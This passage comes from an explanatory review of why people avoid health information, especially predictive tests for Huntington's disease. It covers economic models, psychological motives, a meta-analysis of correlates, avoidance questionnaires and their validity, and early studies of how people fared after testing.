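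People without Huntington's can also be optimistic about a diagnosis. The working paper cites data from Thornton's Malawi research in which about 70% of people who had learned that they had HIV said two years later that their likelihood of having it was low or nil. Some may have doubted the test or been unwilling to admit the truth to an interviewer. But if they believed what they said, people can distort their beliefs without anosognosia, and can do so even after a test, which the optimal expectations model assumes is impossible. Someone who expects to be able to disbelieve a bad result has less to fear from the test.

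The PHAROS researchers could separate the two explanations because they analysed every participant's gene in confidence and could compare the estimates of carriers and non-carriers who had the same movement score. Carriers should be more optimistic than these non-carriers if anosognosia caused the optimism, but the two groups should give similar estimates if people were protecting a comforting belief.

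### Other ways to explain the refusals

The working paper tests two rival models. In one, which it takes from the economist Guy Mayraz, people are wishful thinkers who believe good outcomes to be likelier than they are. They don't choose a belief for its benefits, and they have no access to the true risk. A person's belief is

π = p / (p + (1 − p)k)

where k is 1 for a realist and larger for an optimist. Oster and colleagues note that this model has one advantage over theirs, since beliefs in it rise gradually with the true risk. But no single value of k fits the averages in PHAROS. A k of 1.5 turns a true risk of 50% into a belief of 40%, as in the data, but it turns a true risk of 99% into a belief of more than 98%, when the participants' average was about 52%. The model would need people to become far more wishful as they got sicker.

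Wishful thinkers also have no reason to fear the result, because they expect it to be good. Only the burden of taking the test deters them, so that burden would have to be larger than in the optimal expectations model to explain low testing rates.

The other rival model is a version of Kőszegi's anxious patient, who likes to be unsure. Her feelings in period 1 include the term −b(p − ½)², which is highest at a risk of 50% and falls as she becomes more certain in either direction. This explains why she might refuse a predictive test and later accept a confirmatory one. But the model assumes that her beliefs are accurate, so it can't explain why someone with obvious symptoms would say that she has no chance of carrying the expansion. This objection would be much weaker if anosognosia produced most of those answers.

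### How strong would the dread have to be?

The working paper also estimated δ and Ω from the testing rates and life decisions in PHAROS, assuming that the cost of the test averaged half a percent of the difference between a healthy life and a sick one. The best fit had a δ of 0.968 and values of Ω between 0.856 and 0.958. These printed figures can't all be right, because they put everyone's δ above their Ω, in which case nobody would take the test, yet 2.4% of people take it in the simulation that uses them. The 2013 paper leaves the estimates out.

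In the simulations, making the test free raised the testing rate from 2.4% to 9%, while lowering δ to 0.9 raised it to 55% and raising δ to 1 brought it to zero. Since nobody can observe δ directly, and a small change in it can take the model from nobody testing to most people testing, it is not surprising that some value fits.

Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn (2020), in *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance*, similarly object that Oster and colleagues explained the refusals after the fact by choosing suitable weights. Their own model follows a person from age 20 until death and takes the strength of dread from outside evidence, mainly a study of people diagnosed with HIV when no effective treatment existed. The diagnosis lowered their health-related quality of life by 8% before they had any symptoms.

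Schünemann and colleagues then assumed that their typical 20-year-old had a 50% risk of Huntington's, which would start at 40 and kill him at 60 instead of 77. He did best by refusing the test and believing that his risk was zero, and would have paid about $130,000, or five years' wages, to avoid finding out. He would have been better off with the test only if he couldn't convince himself that his risk was more than slightly below 50%.

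That sum depends heavily on a single survey about HIV, a different disease. Untreated HIV usually led to death within about ten years, so a diagnosis then may have been more distressing than a prediction of illness in middle age. The model also describes one typical person who refuses, and doesn't explain why about one in six people at risk in the UK took the test.

Schünemann and colleagues also applied the model to hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, assuming an effective treatment. In the model, a woman with an average wage takes the test and, if necessary, the treatment. Below a certain wage, treatment costs her too much, so a bad result would only cause dread and she refuses even a free test. So some of the uninsured people who didn't ask for their BRCA1 results may have been avoiding them after all.

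## What motives and circumstances lead people to avoid?

The economic models use a single weight to represent everything a person dislikes about a bad result. Psychologists have tried to work out what that dislike consists of, who feels it more strongly, and in which situations.

### What people may dislike about an answer

A 2010 review by Sweeny and colleagues gives three reasons for not wanting information. It may force people to change a belief they would like to keep, force them to do something they don't want to do, or make them feel bad. For example, a man of 55 who keeps putting off a heart check may enjoy thinking of himself as fit, suspect that he will have to change his diet, or dread the wait for an operation.

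Each motive leads to a different prediction. If people are protecting a belief, those who think they are healthy should avoid tests more than those who already feel ill, because a bad result would overturn that belief. If they want to avoid an obligation, they should avoid tests most when a bad result would commit them to a demanding treatment. If they want to avoid an unpleasant feeling, anxious people should avoid tests more than calm ones.

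A treatment for a disease makes bad news easier to bear, but it can also give some people a reason not to learn their results, because others will expect them to get treated. That duty is small if the treatment is a daily pill and large if it is brain surgery, as AMT-130 requires.

*Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* argues that people avoid information that would oblige them to act partly because it threatens their need to decide things for themselves. Some students in the California herpes experiment seem to have had a similar motive, since they did not want to feel responsible for infecting someone.

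Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, consider reasons for wanting information as well as reasons for avoiding it. They propose that people estimate how information will affect their actions, feelings and understanding, for better or worse, and combine the three estimates into one value. A woman might therefore take a Huntington's test that she dreads and has no practical use for because she wants to understand why she keeps dropping things, a motive that the standard economic account leaves out.

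People seem to differ in which of the three effects they care about most. Neuroscience News' *Whether People Inform Themselves or Remain Ignorant Is Due to Three Factors* describes a study co-led by Sharot, in which most people fell into one of three types. Some mainly considered how the information would make them feel, others mainly considered how useful it would be, and others sought information on subjects they often thought about.

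If everyone can have different weights, though, Sharot and Sunstein's framework can explain almost any choice after the fact. Schünemann and colleagues made the same criticism of the economic model of Huntington's testing. A fairer test would measure a person's weights on some topics and use them to predict what she wants to know about other topics.

### Ignorance that serves a purpose

Ignorance can also be useful in itself. Hertwig and Engel discussed its uses in *Homo ignorans* (2016), and Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, draw on their work to list four motives for choosing it:

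- avoiding the bad feelings that come with bad news
- keeping the pleasure of suspense, as when parents ask not to know their baby's sex
- gaining an advantage over other people, or escaping responsibility
- being fair, as when a court keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury

The fairness motive rarely applies to patients, since it mostly concerns people who judge others. The wish for an advantage matters more, because it depends on who else will learn the result. Someone who declines a test to avoid having to disclose the result to an insurer would probably accept it if the insurer lost the right to ask, but someone who dreads the news would probably still decline.

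### Anticipated regret

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero built a theory around the first two motives. They suggest that people imagine each possible answer, ask whether they would regret having learned it, and then choose either to know or not to know, whichever would bring less regret in the worst case.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero give the example of a 50-year-old woman who could learn when she will die. They invent values for how much each answer would change her satisfaction with life, compared with not knowing: −50 for an early death, 0 for an average lifespan and +20 for a long life. If she finds out, her worst regret is 50. If she doesn't, her worst regret is 20, from missing good news, so she prefers not to know. For a 20-year-old, death is remote and the values might be −10, 0 and +10, which would leave him indifferent.

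This calculation leaves out the probability of each answer. Under the rule, a woman at 50% risk of Huntington's and a woman at 1% risk would make the same choice if they felt the same way about each result, which is hard to believe. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero designed the rule for questions whose probabilities people can't easily estimate, such as whether a marriage will last, and they say it would need extending to cover known risks, which include the risk of Huntington's.

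To regret missing good news, a person must also eventually learn what she missed. People who decline a Huntington's test do learn this, since they either fall ill or grow old without symptoms. Gambling experiments by the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg suggest that expecting such feedback affects people's choices. When choosing between two gambles, 70% of players picked the safer one if they would see only its outcome, but 60% picked the riskier one if they would see only that one's outcome.

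### What Germans and Spaniards did not want to know

To see how common deliberate ignorance is, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had interviewers visit representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain and ask about ten events. In Germany, 88% did not want to know when they would die, 90% did not want to know when their partner would die, and 86.5% of people asked to imagine being newly married did not want to know whether they would divorce. Fewer people turned down happier or more neutral news, from 40% for a baby's sex to 77% for the result of a football match they were about to watch. The Spanish answers were similar. Only about 1% in either country wanted to know everything.

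The survey left out tests for Huntington's and HIV because other researchers had studied them. Its closest question to a medical test was whether people wanted to know what they would die of, and 87% of Germans did not. Offer and colleagues found that 30% avoided medical information. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because a person who knows for certain what will kill her cannot prevent it, while a cancer test might save her life.

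Saying no to an interviewer also has no consequences. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero reply that people do act on such preferences. They cite a Boston study in which 42% of 1,340 pregnant women and partners, when asked just before an ultrasound, did not want to know the baby's sex. But a baby's sex is a pleasant surprise, and people's answers have been a poorer guide to what they do when results could be frightening. In several studies, they said they wanted the information more often than they went on to get it.

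### Does regret explain the answers?

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero indirectly tested their theory that people avoid information to avoid regret. Someone who takes a sure 40 euros instead of an even chance of winning 100 never sees how the gamble would have gone, so she can't regret her choice. If they are right, people who choose the sure amount should be less keen to know their future. Averaged over the ten questions, 73% of people who were cautious about gains did not want to know, compared with 69% of those who preferred the gamble. For losses, the gap was about three percentage points.

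The paper gives these gaps a margin of error of 0.2 points or less, which looks far too small for groups of several hundred people. Both gaps would still be above zero with a more realistic margin of about two points, but a four-point difference explains very little about who wants to know.

People with optional insurance were also less keen to know in 33 of 40 comparisons, as the theory predicts. That count overstates the support for the theory, because the same people appear in every comparison and their answers to the questions about death were closely related. Cautious people might also avoid information without thinking about regret. In Caplin and Leahy's model, some people dislike finding out for the same reason that cautious people dislike bets.

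Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero acknowledge that they did not measure regret. *Predictors of Information Avoidance* (2011) reports two studies that did, on romantic relationships and physical attractiveness. Compared with people who sought information, those who avoided it expected more regret from seeking it and less from avoiding it. This supports the theory, though people may also describe their feelings in a way that justifies a choice they have already made.

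The evidence on age fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that people want to know less as an event approaches. In the two surveys, 92% of people over 50 did not want to know when their partner would die, compared with 87% of those aged 18 to 35. But in the 43 studies of medical information that recorded age, older people avoided it slightly less than younger people. In PHAROS, the people with the most signs of Huntington's were also the most likely to take the test, although those signs indicated a higher risk of the disease as well as a nearer onset.

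### What goes with avoidance

A meta-analysis by Offer and colleagues allows a rough check of these theories, though they did not set out to test them. Besides estimating how common avoidance is, they pooled 350 estimates of how it relates to 19 characteristics of people and their circumstances. They express each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated.

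| Characteristic | Average correlation | Studies | Range across studies | Avoidance if high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stigma | 0.36 | 3 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 40% / 20% |
| Self-efficacy | −0.28 | 12 | −0.47 to −0.10 | 22% / 38% |
| Information overload | 0.26 | 12 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 37% / 23% |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | 13 | −0.73 to 0.01 | 23% / 37% |
| Fatalism | 0.20 | 12 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 36% / 24% |
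| Anxiety | 0.14 | 19 | −0.25 to 0.67 | 34% / 26% |
| Perceived threat | 0.00 | 19 | −0.42 to 0.28 | 30% / 30% |

Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that she can manage what a situation demands. Fatalism is the belief that what happens is outside her control, and information overload is the feeling of having more information than she can deal with.

The last column shows what each correlation would mean if 30% of people avoided information and both correlated characteristics followed a bell curve. It splits people into a half with more of a characteristic and a half with less, and compares how often the two halves avoid information. At a correlation of 0.36, 40% of the people who expect more stigma would avoid information, compared with 20% of the rest. Expected stigma would account for 13% of the variation in avoidance (the square of 0.36), self-efficacy for 8% and anxiety for only 2%.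 These shares can't be added up, because a person who feels overloaded probably also feels less able to cope.

If people avoided information mainly to escape bad feelings, anxiety should correlate strongly with avoidance, but its correlation is one of the weaker ones in the table. There is even less support for the idea that people are protecting a belief in their own good health, since those who considered themselves healthy avoided slightly less (−0.12), perhaps because they expected good news. Information overload doesn't fit any of Sweeny and colleagues' three reasons well. A man who has received six leaflets about his prostate may leave the seventh unread because he is tired of leaflets rather than afraid of what he might learn.

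### How far to trust the numbers

The correlation with stigma is the largest but rests on the least evidence, three studies with a total of 1,782 people. Offer and colleagues give it a confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.49, but a method that accounts for how poorly three studies can estimate the variation between studies would give roughly 0.06 to 0.66. Offer and colleagues calculate that four unpublished studies finding no relationship would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, compared with 107 for self-efficacy. People who fear stigma may be protecting their privacy rather than avoiding the knowledge itself.

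Studies of the same characteristic often disagree about how it relates to avoidance. In one study, anxious people avoided information far more than others did (a correlation of 0.67), while in another they avoided it less (−0.25). The average correlation across studies, 0.14, is therefore a poor guide to how anxious patients will behave at any particular clinic.

Offer and colleagues report that trust matters more in Africa, where the correlation is −0.73, than in North America, where it is −0.20. But −0.73 is the most extreme value among all 13 studies, so the African figure apparently comes from a single study. That is too little evidence for their suggestion that health policies should treat trust differently in different regions. Without that study, the overall average would be about −0.21 instead of −0.25.

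None of these correlations shows what causes avoidance, since most of the studies are observational and the influence could run either way. People who distrust doctors may stay away from them, which also gives them fewer chances to meet a doctor they trust. Someone who avoids reading about cancer will probably find the subject more confusing when she has to face it. Bad experiences in hospital could also both lower people's trust and confidence and make them avoid appointments.

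Offer and colleagues warn against blaming avoidance on people's characters, because stigma and information overload depend on their surroundings. The warning is sensible, but the studies measured perceived stigma and overload, which can differ greatly between two patients with the same neighbours and the same leaflets.

### Why perceived threat does not predict avoidance

The most surprising figure in the table is the zero for perceived threat. People who feel more threatened by a disease should avoid information about it more if they avoid information out of fear, and less if they seek it because it is useful.

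The 19 studies, with 32,510 participants, provide evidence for a zero average. Offer and colleagues calculated that the data were 15.6 times as likely if the average correlation was zero as if it was not. But the spread between studies implies that the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so it could easily be 0.2 in one clinic and −0.2 in another.

A threat may drive some people towards information and others away from it. In the economic model of Huntington's testing, a higher risk can make the test more or less attractive, depending on how strong a person's dread is. A study that included both kinds of people might therefore find no overall relationship between threat and avoidance.

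Several findings fit this reading. In the herpes experiment, more students paid to avoid the test for the worse virus than the test for the milder one, but slightly more also paid to get it. People whose close relatives had the disease in question were more likely to want a BRCA1 result, but also more likely to decline an Alzheimer's risk score. *Exploring the roles of fear and powerlessness* found that COVID-19 patients who thought the epidemic riskier avoided information about it more, and contrasts this with an earlier study of students and climate change that found the opposite. But none of these findings shows the same threat leading similar people to respond in opposite ways, since the diseases, topics and participants differed. The herpes experiment comes closest, but its numbers were small.

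The other reading is that a threat leads to avoidance only when people feel unable to cope with it. This idea comes from Kim Witte's extended parallel model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. As *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance* summarises it, a person first judges how serious a threat is. If it frightens her, she considers whether the recommended response would work. If she is confident that it would, she deals with the danger. If she isn't, she tries to control her fear, for example by avoiding the subject.

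If Witte is right, greater threat should be associated with more avoidance among people with low self-efficacy and less among people with high self-efficacy. The correlation of −0.28 between self-efficacy and avoidance is consistent with this, but it would also arise if people with high self-efficacy avoided less regardless of how threatened they felt. Offer and colleagues pooled each characteristic separately, so their results can't show whether the effect of threat depends on self-efficacy.

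A survey of older adults in England comes closer to testing this. *Does psychosocial stress exacerbate avoidant responses to cancer information* reports that 13% of people with no fear of cancer avoided at least one kind of cancer information, compared with 24% of those with moderate fear and 35% of those with high fear. Fear and avoidance were more strongly related among people under more stress, who were presumably less able to cope. However, that difference only just reached statistical significance, and stress is not the same as low confidence. Fear was also associated with avoidance among less stressed people, which counts against the idea that fear matters only when people can't cope.

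The experimental results are similarly mixed. Dawson and her colleagues found that treatability matters, which fits Witte's theory, but it made no difference in Howell and Shepperd's simulated doctor's visit. Reflecting on one's values did make a difference there, possibly by helping people feel able to cope. The German survey *A gendered perspective of information behaviors, its drivers, and barriers* also starts from the assumption that self-esteem, optimism and a habit of reflecting on one's values help people face threatening health information.

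Both readings could be right if a person's ability to cope decides whether she seeks out or avoids threatening information. Discover's *Why We Sometimes Avoid the Truth* describes a model of this kind, in which people choose whichever discomfort, knowing or not knowing, feels more manageable at the time. A woman might open a hospital letter in a quiet week but leave it sealed in the week of her father's funeral.

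The English survey also suggests that fear and perceived threat differ. A man can know that his risk of cancer is high without being very afraid of it. A high risk makes a test both more useful and more frightening, so its effects on avoidance may cancel out, whereas fear reflects only how frightening the test is.

Avoidance may also change how threatened people say they feel. Many PHAROS participants with visible signs of Huntington's underestimated their risk. If avoiding information lets people believe they are safe, some of the most determined avoiders will report feeling little threat, which would hide a real tendency for frightened people to avoid information. Researchers can't detect this with a survey that asks about threat and avoidance at the same time. They would have to ask people how threatened and how confident they felt before offering a test, then see who declined.

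## How is the tendency to avoid information measured?

Researchers can rarely watch people turn down a test, so many of them ask people what they would want to know. Avoidance scales are questionnaires that score how strongly a person prefers not to learn something. Many reported links between avoidance and stigma, anxiety or self-efficacy are based on these scores, which are useful only if people who score high actually avoid more information.

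### The Information Avoidance Scale

The psychologists Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd published the Information Avoidance Scale in 2016. It has eight statements with a blank in each, such as "I would rather not know ___", and people mark how strongly they agree. Researchers fill the blank with the topic they are studying. *The impact of magnetic resonance imaging anxiety on treatment adherence*, for example, used "the results of the MRI examination".

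Four of the statements express a wish not to know and four express a wish to know. Researchers reverse the answers to the statements about wanting to know so that a higher score always means more avoidance. If answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), reversing an answer means subtracting it from 6.

Suppose a man at 50% risk of Huntington's fills in the scale about his own test result.

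| Statement, in short | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather not know | 4 | 4 |
| Would avoid learning it | 3 | 3 |
| Wants to know even if it is upsetting | 2 | 4 (reversed) |
| Ignorance is sometimes bliss | 5 | 5 |
| Wants to know | 3 | 3 (reversed) |
| Can think of situations where he would rather not know | 5 | 5 |
| Thinks it is important to know | 4 | 2 (reversed) |
| Wants to know immediately | 1 | 5 (reversed) |

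His points total 31, for an average score of 3.9. Since 3 is neutral, he leans towards not knowing, even though he agrees the result is important. Almost anyone could agree with two of the statements, because even a person who plans to take the test tomorrow can think of situations in which she would rather not know. Without those two, his score would be 3.5.

*Information Unwantedness and the Decision to Avoid Health Information* (Hua, 2022) reports that researchers have validated the scale with adults in general, high school and college students, and adults from poorer backgrounds. Researchers usually report its reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to the different statements agree closely. *Research on health information avoidance behavior and influencing factors of cancer patients* gives an alpha of 0.89 for the eight statements.

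Howell and Shepperd also made a two-statement version. Hua tested versions with two, four and six statements about a person's risk of a disease, and the two-statement version predicted people's choices about as well as the longer ones. Its statements are that the person would rather not know her risk right now and that she wants to know it immediately.

### Newer versions

Because the scale is easy to reword, researchers often change more than the blank. Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers (2020) extended it to nine statements for the pandemic in *COVID-19 Information Avoidance Scale*. One new statement is about limiting how much information one receives, which is sensible for someone who has already heard the day's infection figures.

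*Health Information Avoidance and eHealth Literacy in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) added two statements to its questionnaire for patients aged 14 to 71, one about not wanting to meet information that contradicts one's beliefs and one about fear of wrong information. Patients who agree with the first may be practising selective exposure, and those who agree with the second may only be careful about what they read online, so neither answer necessarily shows that they avoid news about their own health. In a reliability check with 25 people, the questionnaire had an alpha of 0.74, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.87.

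The MRI study justifies using the scale by noting that other researchers have applied it widely to Chinese patients. That does not show that the translated statements mean the same thing to patients in China as the originals do to Americans. "Ignorance is bliss", for instance, is an English proverb and may not carry the same meaning in translation.

The study of cancer patients used five of the eight statements and counted anyone who scored more than 40% as an avoider. If that means 40% of the maximum, and answers run from 1 to 5, the cut-off is 10 points out of 25. A patient who gives the neutral answer to all five statements scores 15 and would count as an avoider. A researcher using this rule would find a lot of avoidance in almost any group, because a score above 40% doesn't show that someone has refused information.

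### The Information Preferences Scale

Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020), in *Measuring Information Preferences*, suspected that people don't like to think of themselves as avoiding information, and so would deny it if asked in general terms. They wrote short scenarios instead. In one, a doctor has asked enough questions to estimate a patient's life expectancy, and the respondent answers the question "Do you want to know how long you can expect to live?"

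The scale has 13 questions: three about health, three about money, five about how other people see the respondent, and two general ones. Answers run from 1 (definitely don't want to know) to 4 (definitely want to know), and the score is their average. A high score means that a person wants information, whereas on Howell and Shepperd's scale it means that they tend to avoid it.

Ho and colleagues developed the questions in four pilot studies and then tested them on three groups of American online workers, with 380, 499 and 1,459 people in the analyses. In the first group, 32% of all answers were "probably" or "definitely" not. In every group, 20 or 21% did not want to know their risk of Alzheimer's.

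In the three groups, 44%, 37% and 21% did not want to know their life expectancy, but the 21% looks like a printing error. The third group's figures for the first and last health questions appear to be swapped, as do those for the first and last money questions. Swapping them back brings all four within two points of the second group's figures.

During the pilots, Ho and colleagues dropped questions about delay, such as whether a person would set a bill aside to open later, because the answers didn't fit with those to the other questions. This made the scale more consistent but also narrower, since delay is a form of avoidance. The man who put off his Huntington's test until he and his partner wanted children could have scored as someone who wants to know.

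The alpha for all 13 questions was 0.86, 0.80 and 0.77 in the three groups, which is lower than for Howell and Shepperd's scale. A lower alpha doesn't mean that the scale is worse. If every question correlates equally with every other, then

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the correlation between any two. Hua's four-statement version has an r of about 0.76, which gives an alpha of 0.93 even though it is so short. An alpha of 0.77 from 13 questions implies an r of only about 0.2. Hua's four statements ask nearly the same thing four times, while the scenarios range from life expectancy to the price of theatre tickets. The three money questions have too little in common to make a good scale of their own, with an alpha between 0.49 and 0.61.

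### Single questions and other measures

Large surveys often have room for just one question. Some rounds of the US National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS) have asked people how far they agree that they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. The six HINTS rounds that Offer and colleagues pooled had between 639 and 7,674 respondents each. Samples like these represent the country far better than online workers do, but researchers can't calculate an alpha from one question, and if a respondent misreads it, there are no other answers to offset the mistake.

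Other scales measure what people say they do rather than what they want. *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance* used five statements by Yang and Kahlor, such as "I tune out information about the pandemic", which people answered on a scale from "never" to "always" (alpha = 0.94). Chae and colleagues wrote four similar statements about cancer, including ones about avoiding the subject with a doctor and not reading about it on the internet.

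In 1987, the psychologist Suzanne Miller published a questionnaire on how people respond to threat. Respondents imagine four frightening situations, such as a visit to the dentist or a plane that suddenly dives, and tick the things they would do. Some options are "monitoring", or looking out for information about the threat, and the others are "blunting", or distracting oneself from it. The researcher counts the ticks of each kind.

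Blunting resembles cognitive avoidance, but it is a poor measure of whether someone will refuse information. A woman who reads a novel in the waiting room to avoid thinking about her biopsy may still want the result as soon as it is ready. Only one of the four situations in the blunting questionnaire, a visit to the dentist, is medical.

### Do the scores predict real refusals?

Many studies compare people's avoidance scores with their intentions. For example, *Information avoidance tendencies, threat management resources, and interest in genetic sequencing feedback*, by Taber, Klein and colleagues, examined whether people's general tendency to avoid information predicted their intention to receive genetic results. But intentions are also self-reported, and people at risk of Huntington's disease have often intended to take a test that they never took. A better check is to offer people real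 information and see who declines it.

Hua had 1,651 adults complete an online calculator for their risk of one of six diseases, including diabetes, stroke and lung cancer. She then asked whether they wanted to see their result. "Yes" was already selected, so anyone who didn't want to know had to change the answer, and 10.7% did.

People with higher scores on Hua's statements were much more likely to refuse. Each additional point on the two-statement version multiplied the odds of refusing by 5.6. If 5% of people with a score of 2 refused, for example, about 23% of those with a score of 3 would refuse, and 62% of those with a score of 4.

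Chae's statements about behaviour predicted refusals much less well. Each point multiplied the odds of refusal by only 1.5, and the scores added nothing once Hua also took people's wishes into account. She concludes that Howell and Shepperd's statements measure how unwanted the information is, rather than a habit of avoiding it. The distinction makes sense, since a healthy 25-year-old might never read about strokes because the subject bores him.

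The odds ratio of 5.6 is probably too high, because participants responded to the statements after making their choice. Someone who has just refused her result is likely to say that she didn't want it. In a second study with 266 people, Hua put the statements before the choice, and people with higher scores were again more likely to refuse.

Ho and colleagues ran a harder test of the scenarios, with 1,459 participants who took two surveys two weeks apart. Each survey offered them a website with information they might not like, such as an estimate of their burnout risk or retirement income, or information about climate change, the gender pay gap or politics. People who scored higher on the scenarios were more likely to accept, and each additional point multiplied the odds by 1.8. If half of the people with an average score accepted, about 65% of those who scored one point higher would accept,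 and one point is nearly two standard deviations. The scenarios predicted acceptance about as well when they and the offer were two weeks apart as when they were in the same survey.

Howell and Shepperd's scale did not predict these choices (odds ratio 0.95). When Ho and colleagues entered both scales into one calculation, people with higher avoidance scores were slightly more likely to accept the information (odds ratio 1.3), the opposite of what the scale should predict. Ho and colleagues call this result non-significant, but its p-value of 0.009 is significant by the usual standard. The result probably arises because the two scales overlap, not because avoiders like information.

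The same kind of statement therefore predicted refusals well in Hua's study but not at all in Ho and colleagues', probably because of the wording. Hua's participants responded to statements about the exact result they were offered. Ho and colleagues filled the blanks in their statements with "my health", "my finances" and "how others perceive me", then offered websites on subjects as distant as presidential fundraising. A researcher who wants to predict who will decline a Huntington's test should ask about that test specifically, not about health information in general.

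### Why stated and actual refusals differ

In Ho and colleagues' third group, far more people declined the websites than said in the scenarios that they wouldn't want to know.

| Topic | Did not want to know, by question | Declined the website in the first survey | Declined it in the second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20–38% | 74% | 50% |
| Money | 17–44% | 77% | 56% |
| How others see them | 23–40% | 87% | 71% |

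Some of these people may have been avoiding bad news, but most probably had more ordinary reasons. Participants who only had to decide about a website earned 20 cents for the survey, or 50 cents after a reminder, and nothing extra for reading about burnout. The site in the last row required people to upload a photograph so it could score their trustworthiness, which many would refuse to do for privacy reasons.

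With cancer, by contrast, fewer people refused information than said they would. Hua cites earlier research in which nearly 40% of Americans said they would rather not learn their risk of cancer. Among the people who used her calculators, only 9% refused to learn their risk of melanoma and 10% their risk of lung cancer. Those volunteers had agreed to fill in a risk calculator, so they were probably less reluctant than the public. Her design also made finding out the easier choice, since the result was one click away with "yes" already selected, whereas Ho and colleagues' participants had to make an effort to find out.

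Whether people refuse a real test depends on effort, payment and which answer is the default, as well as on their wish not to know. Even a questionnaire that measured this wish perfectly would predict refusals imperfectly, so real refusals are an imperfect standard for judging questionnaires. Because of these other influences, researchers also can't correct a survey figure by a fixed amount to get the share who would really refuse a test.

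### Is avoidance a general trait?

If avoidance is a trait, a person's score should be similar from one month to the next. Ho and colleagues gave their questions to the same 499 people twice, four weeks apart, and the two scores correlated at 0.64. At that correlation, about 72% of people who score in the top half the first time will score there again. The correlation for the health questions was slightly higher, at 0.67. This is reasonable stability for a short questionnaire, but four weeks is too short to tell us much about stability over the years that people at risk of Huntington's have to decide whether to be tested.

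People's tendency to avoid information about one topic is only moderately related to their tendency to avoid it about another. After adjusting for measurement error, Ho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between avoiding information about health and about money, 0.48 between money and how others see them, and 0.54 between health and how others see them. If avoidance were a single general trait, these correlations would all be close to 1. A correlation of 0.39 means that how much people avoid health information explains about 15% of the variation in how much they avoid financial information.

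The 13 questions also predicted who would look at information on the pay gap and climate change, which the scenarios don't cover. This is some evidence of a general tendency to avoid information. Curiosity could explain part of the result, since curious people scored higher. The more specific questions predicted behavior less well. The money questions predicted who would look at the figures on pay but not who would use the retirement calculator.

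The situation can affect whether people avoid information more than their individual tendencies do. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two surveys. In the table above, 74% of people in the first survey declined the burnout website, compared with 50% in the second. The researchers estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in a person's score changed the likelihood of declining by about 13 percentage points, roughly half the gap between the surveys.

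Hua found a much larger effect in her third study, which had 448 participants and used the fictional TAA deficiency. When the instructions stressed what a bad result would oblige people to do, 66% refused to learn their risk, compared with 14% in the control group. When the instructions stressed that the condition was untreatable, 10% refused. These differences came from the instructions rather than from people's personalities, so a general questionnaire could not have predicted them.

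A general score can also misclassify an individual. A questionnaire about "my genome" would probably have classed James Watson as someone who wants to know, even though he asked not to be told his APOE result.

### What else an answer can reflect

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Howell and Shepperd's full scale corrects for this well, because someone who marks "agree" for all eight statements gets a neutral score of 3. Only one of the five statements in the cancer study is about wanting to know, so the same person would score 3.6 and look like an avoider. Yang and Kahlor's statements and the single HINTS question are all worded in the same direction, so those measures don't correct for this tendency.

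Hua's data suggest that the direction of the wording affects people's answers. In her four-statement version, the two statements about not wanting to know correlated at 0.90 with each other, and the two about wanting to know correlated at 0.85. Correlations between the two pairs were only about 0.7. Some people may have agreed too readily, or missed that a statement had changed direction.

Misunderstanding the questions can also make people look more avoidant than they are. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3, while the average in Hua's first study was about 1.9. If three in ten people answered at random and the rest averaged 1.9, the group's average would be 2.2. This is a problem for findings like that of *Double burden of COVID-19 knowledge deficit*, in which people with lower health literacy scored higher on avoidance however the researchers measured literacy. People who find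 health information hard to follow may well avoid it more, but they may also have more trouble with the questionnaire.

Many validation studies can't show how large this problem is because they recruit online workers, who often fill in questionnaires. For *Agency beliefs are associated with lower health information avoidance*, Orom, Schofield and colleagues instead used two representative samples of American adults, which are closer to the mix of people a clinic would see.

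Embarrassment seems to distort respondents' answers less than one might expect. People judge those who avoid health information more harshly than those who seek it, so respondents have a reason to hide their avoidance. But Hua reports that Howell and Shepperd found no significant link between avoiding health information and a tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Ho and colleagues still think their own figures, if anything, understate avoidance.

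When a survey asks people how likely they are to get cancer, "don't know" is a hard answer to interpret. Respondents who give it may never have thought about the question, may not understand percentages, or may prefer not to think about it. Researchers who drop these answers as missing may lose people who avoid information, while those who treat them as a sign of avoidance will also count people who are only uninformed. They could separate the two groups by offering respondents an estimate of their risk and recording who takes it.

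## Are people who decline worse off than people who find out?

Before clinics began offering predictive tests for Huntington's disease, many people worried that bad results would lead to breakdowns and suicides. If such reactions were common, people who refuse the test would be avoiding real harm, but if they were rare, refusing might mean giving up useful knowledge to avoid temporary distress.

### What happened to people who took the Huntington's test

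*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year after their results. Researchers had not yet identified the faulty gene, so laboratories estimated a person's risk by comparing DNA near it with that of relatives. Thirty-seven people learned that their risk had gone up, 58 learned that it had gone down, and 40 had no change. Everyone had counselling before and after the test. They answered questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before the test, about a week after the result, and after six and 12 months.

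People who got good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. Those who got bad news were not significantly worse on any measure, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The people whose risk had not changed did worst. Their well-being was below its starting level at every follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed than the people who had learned they would probably develop the disease.

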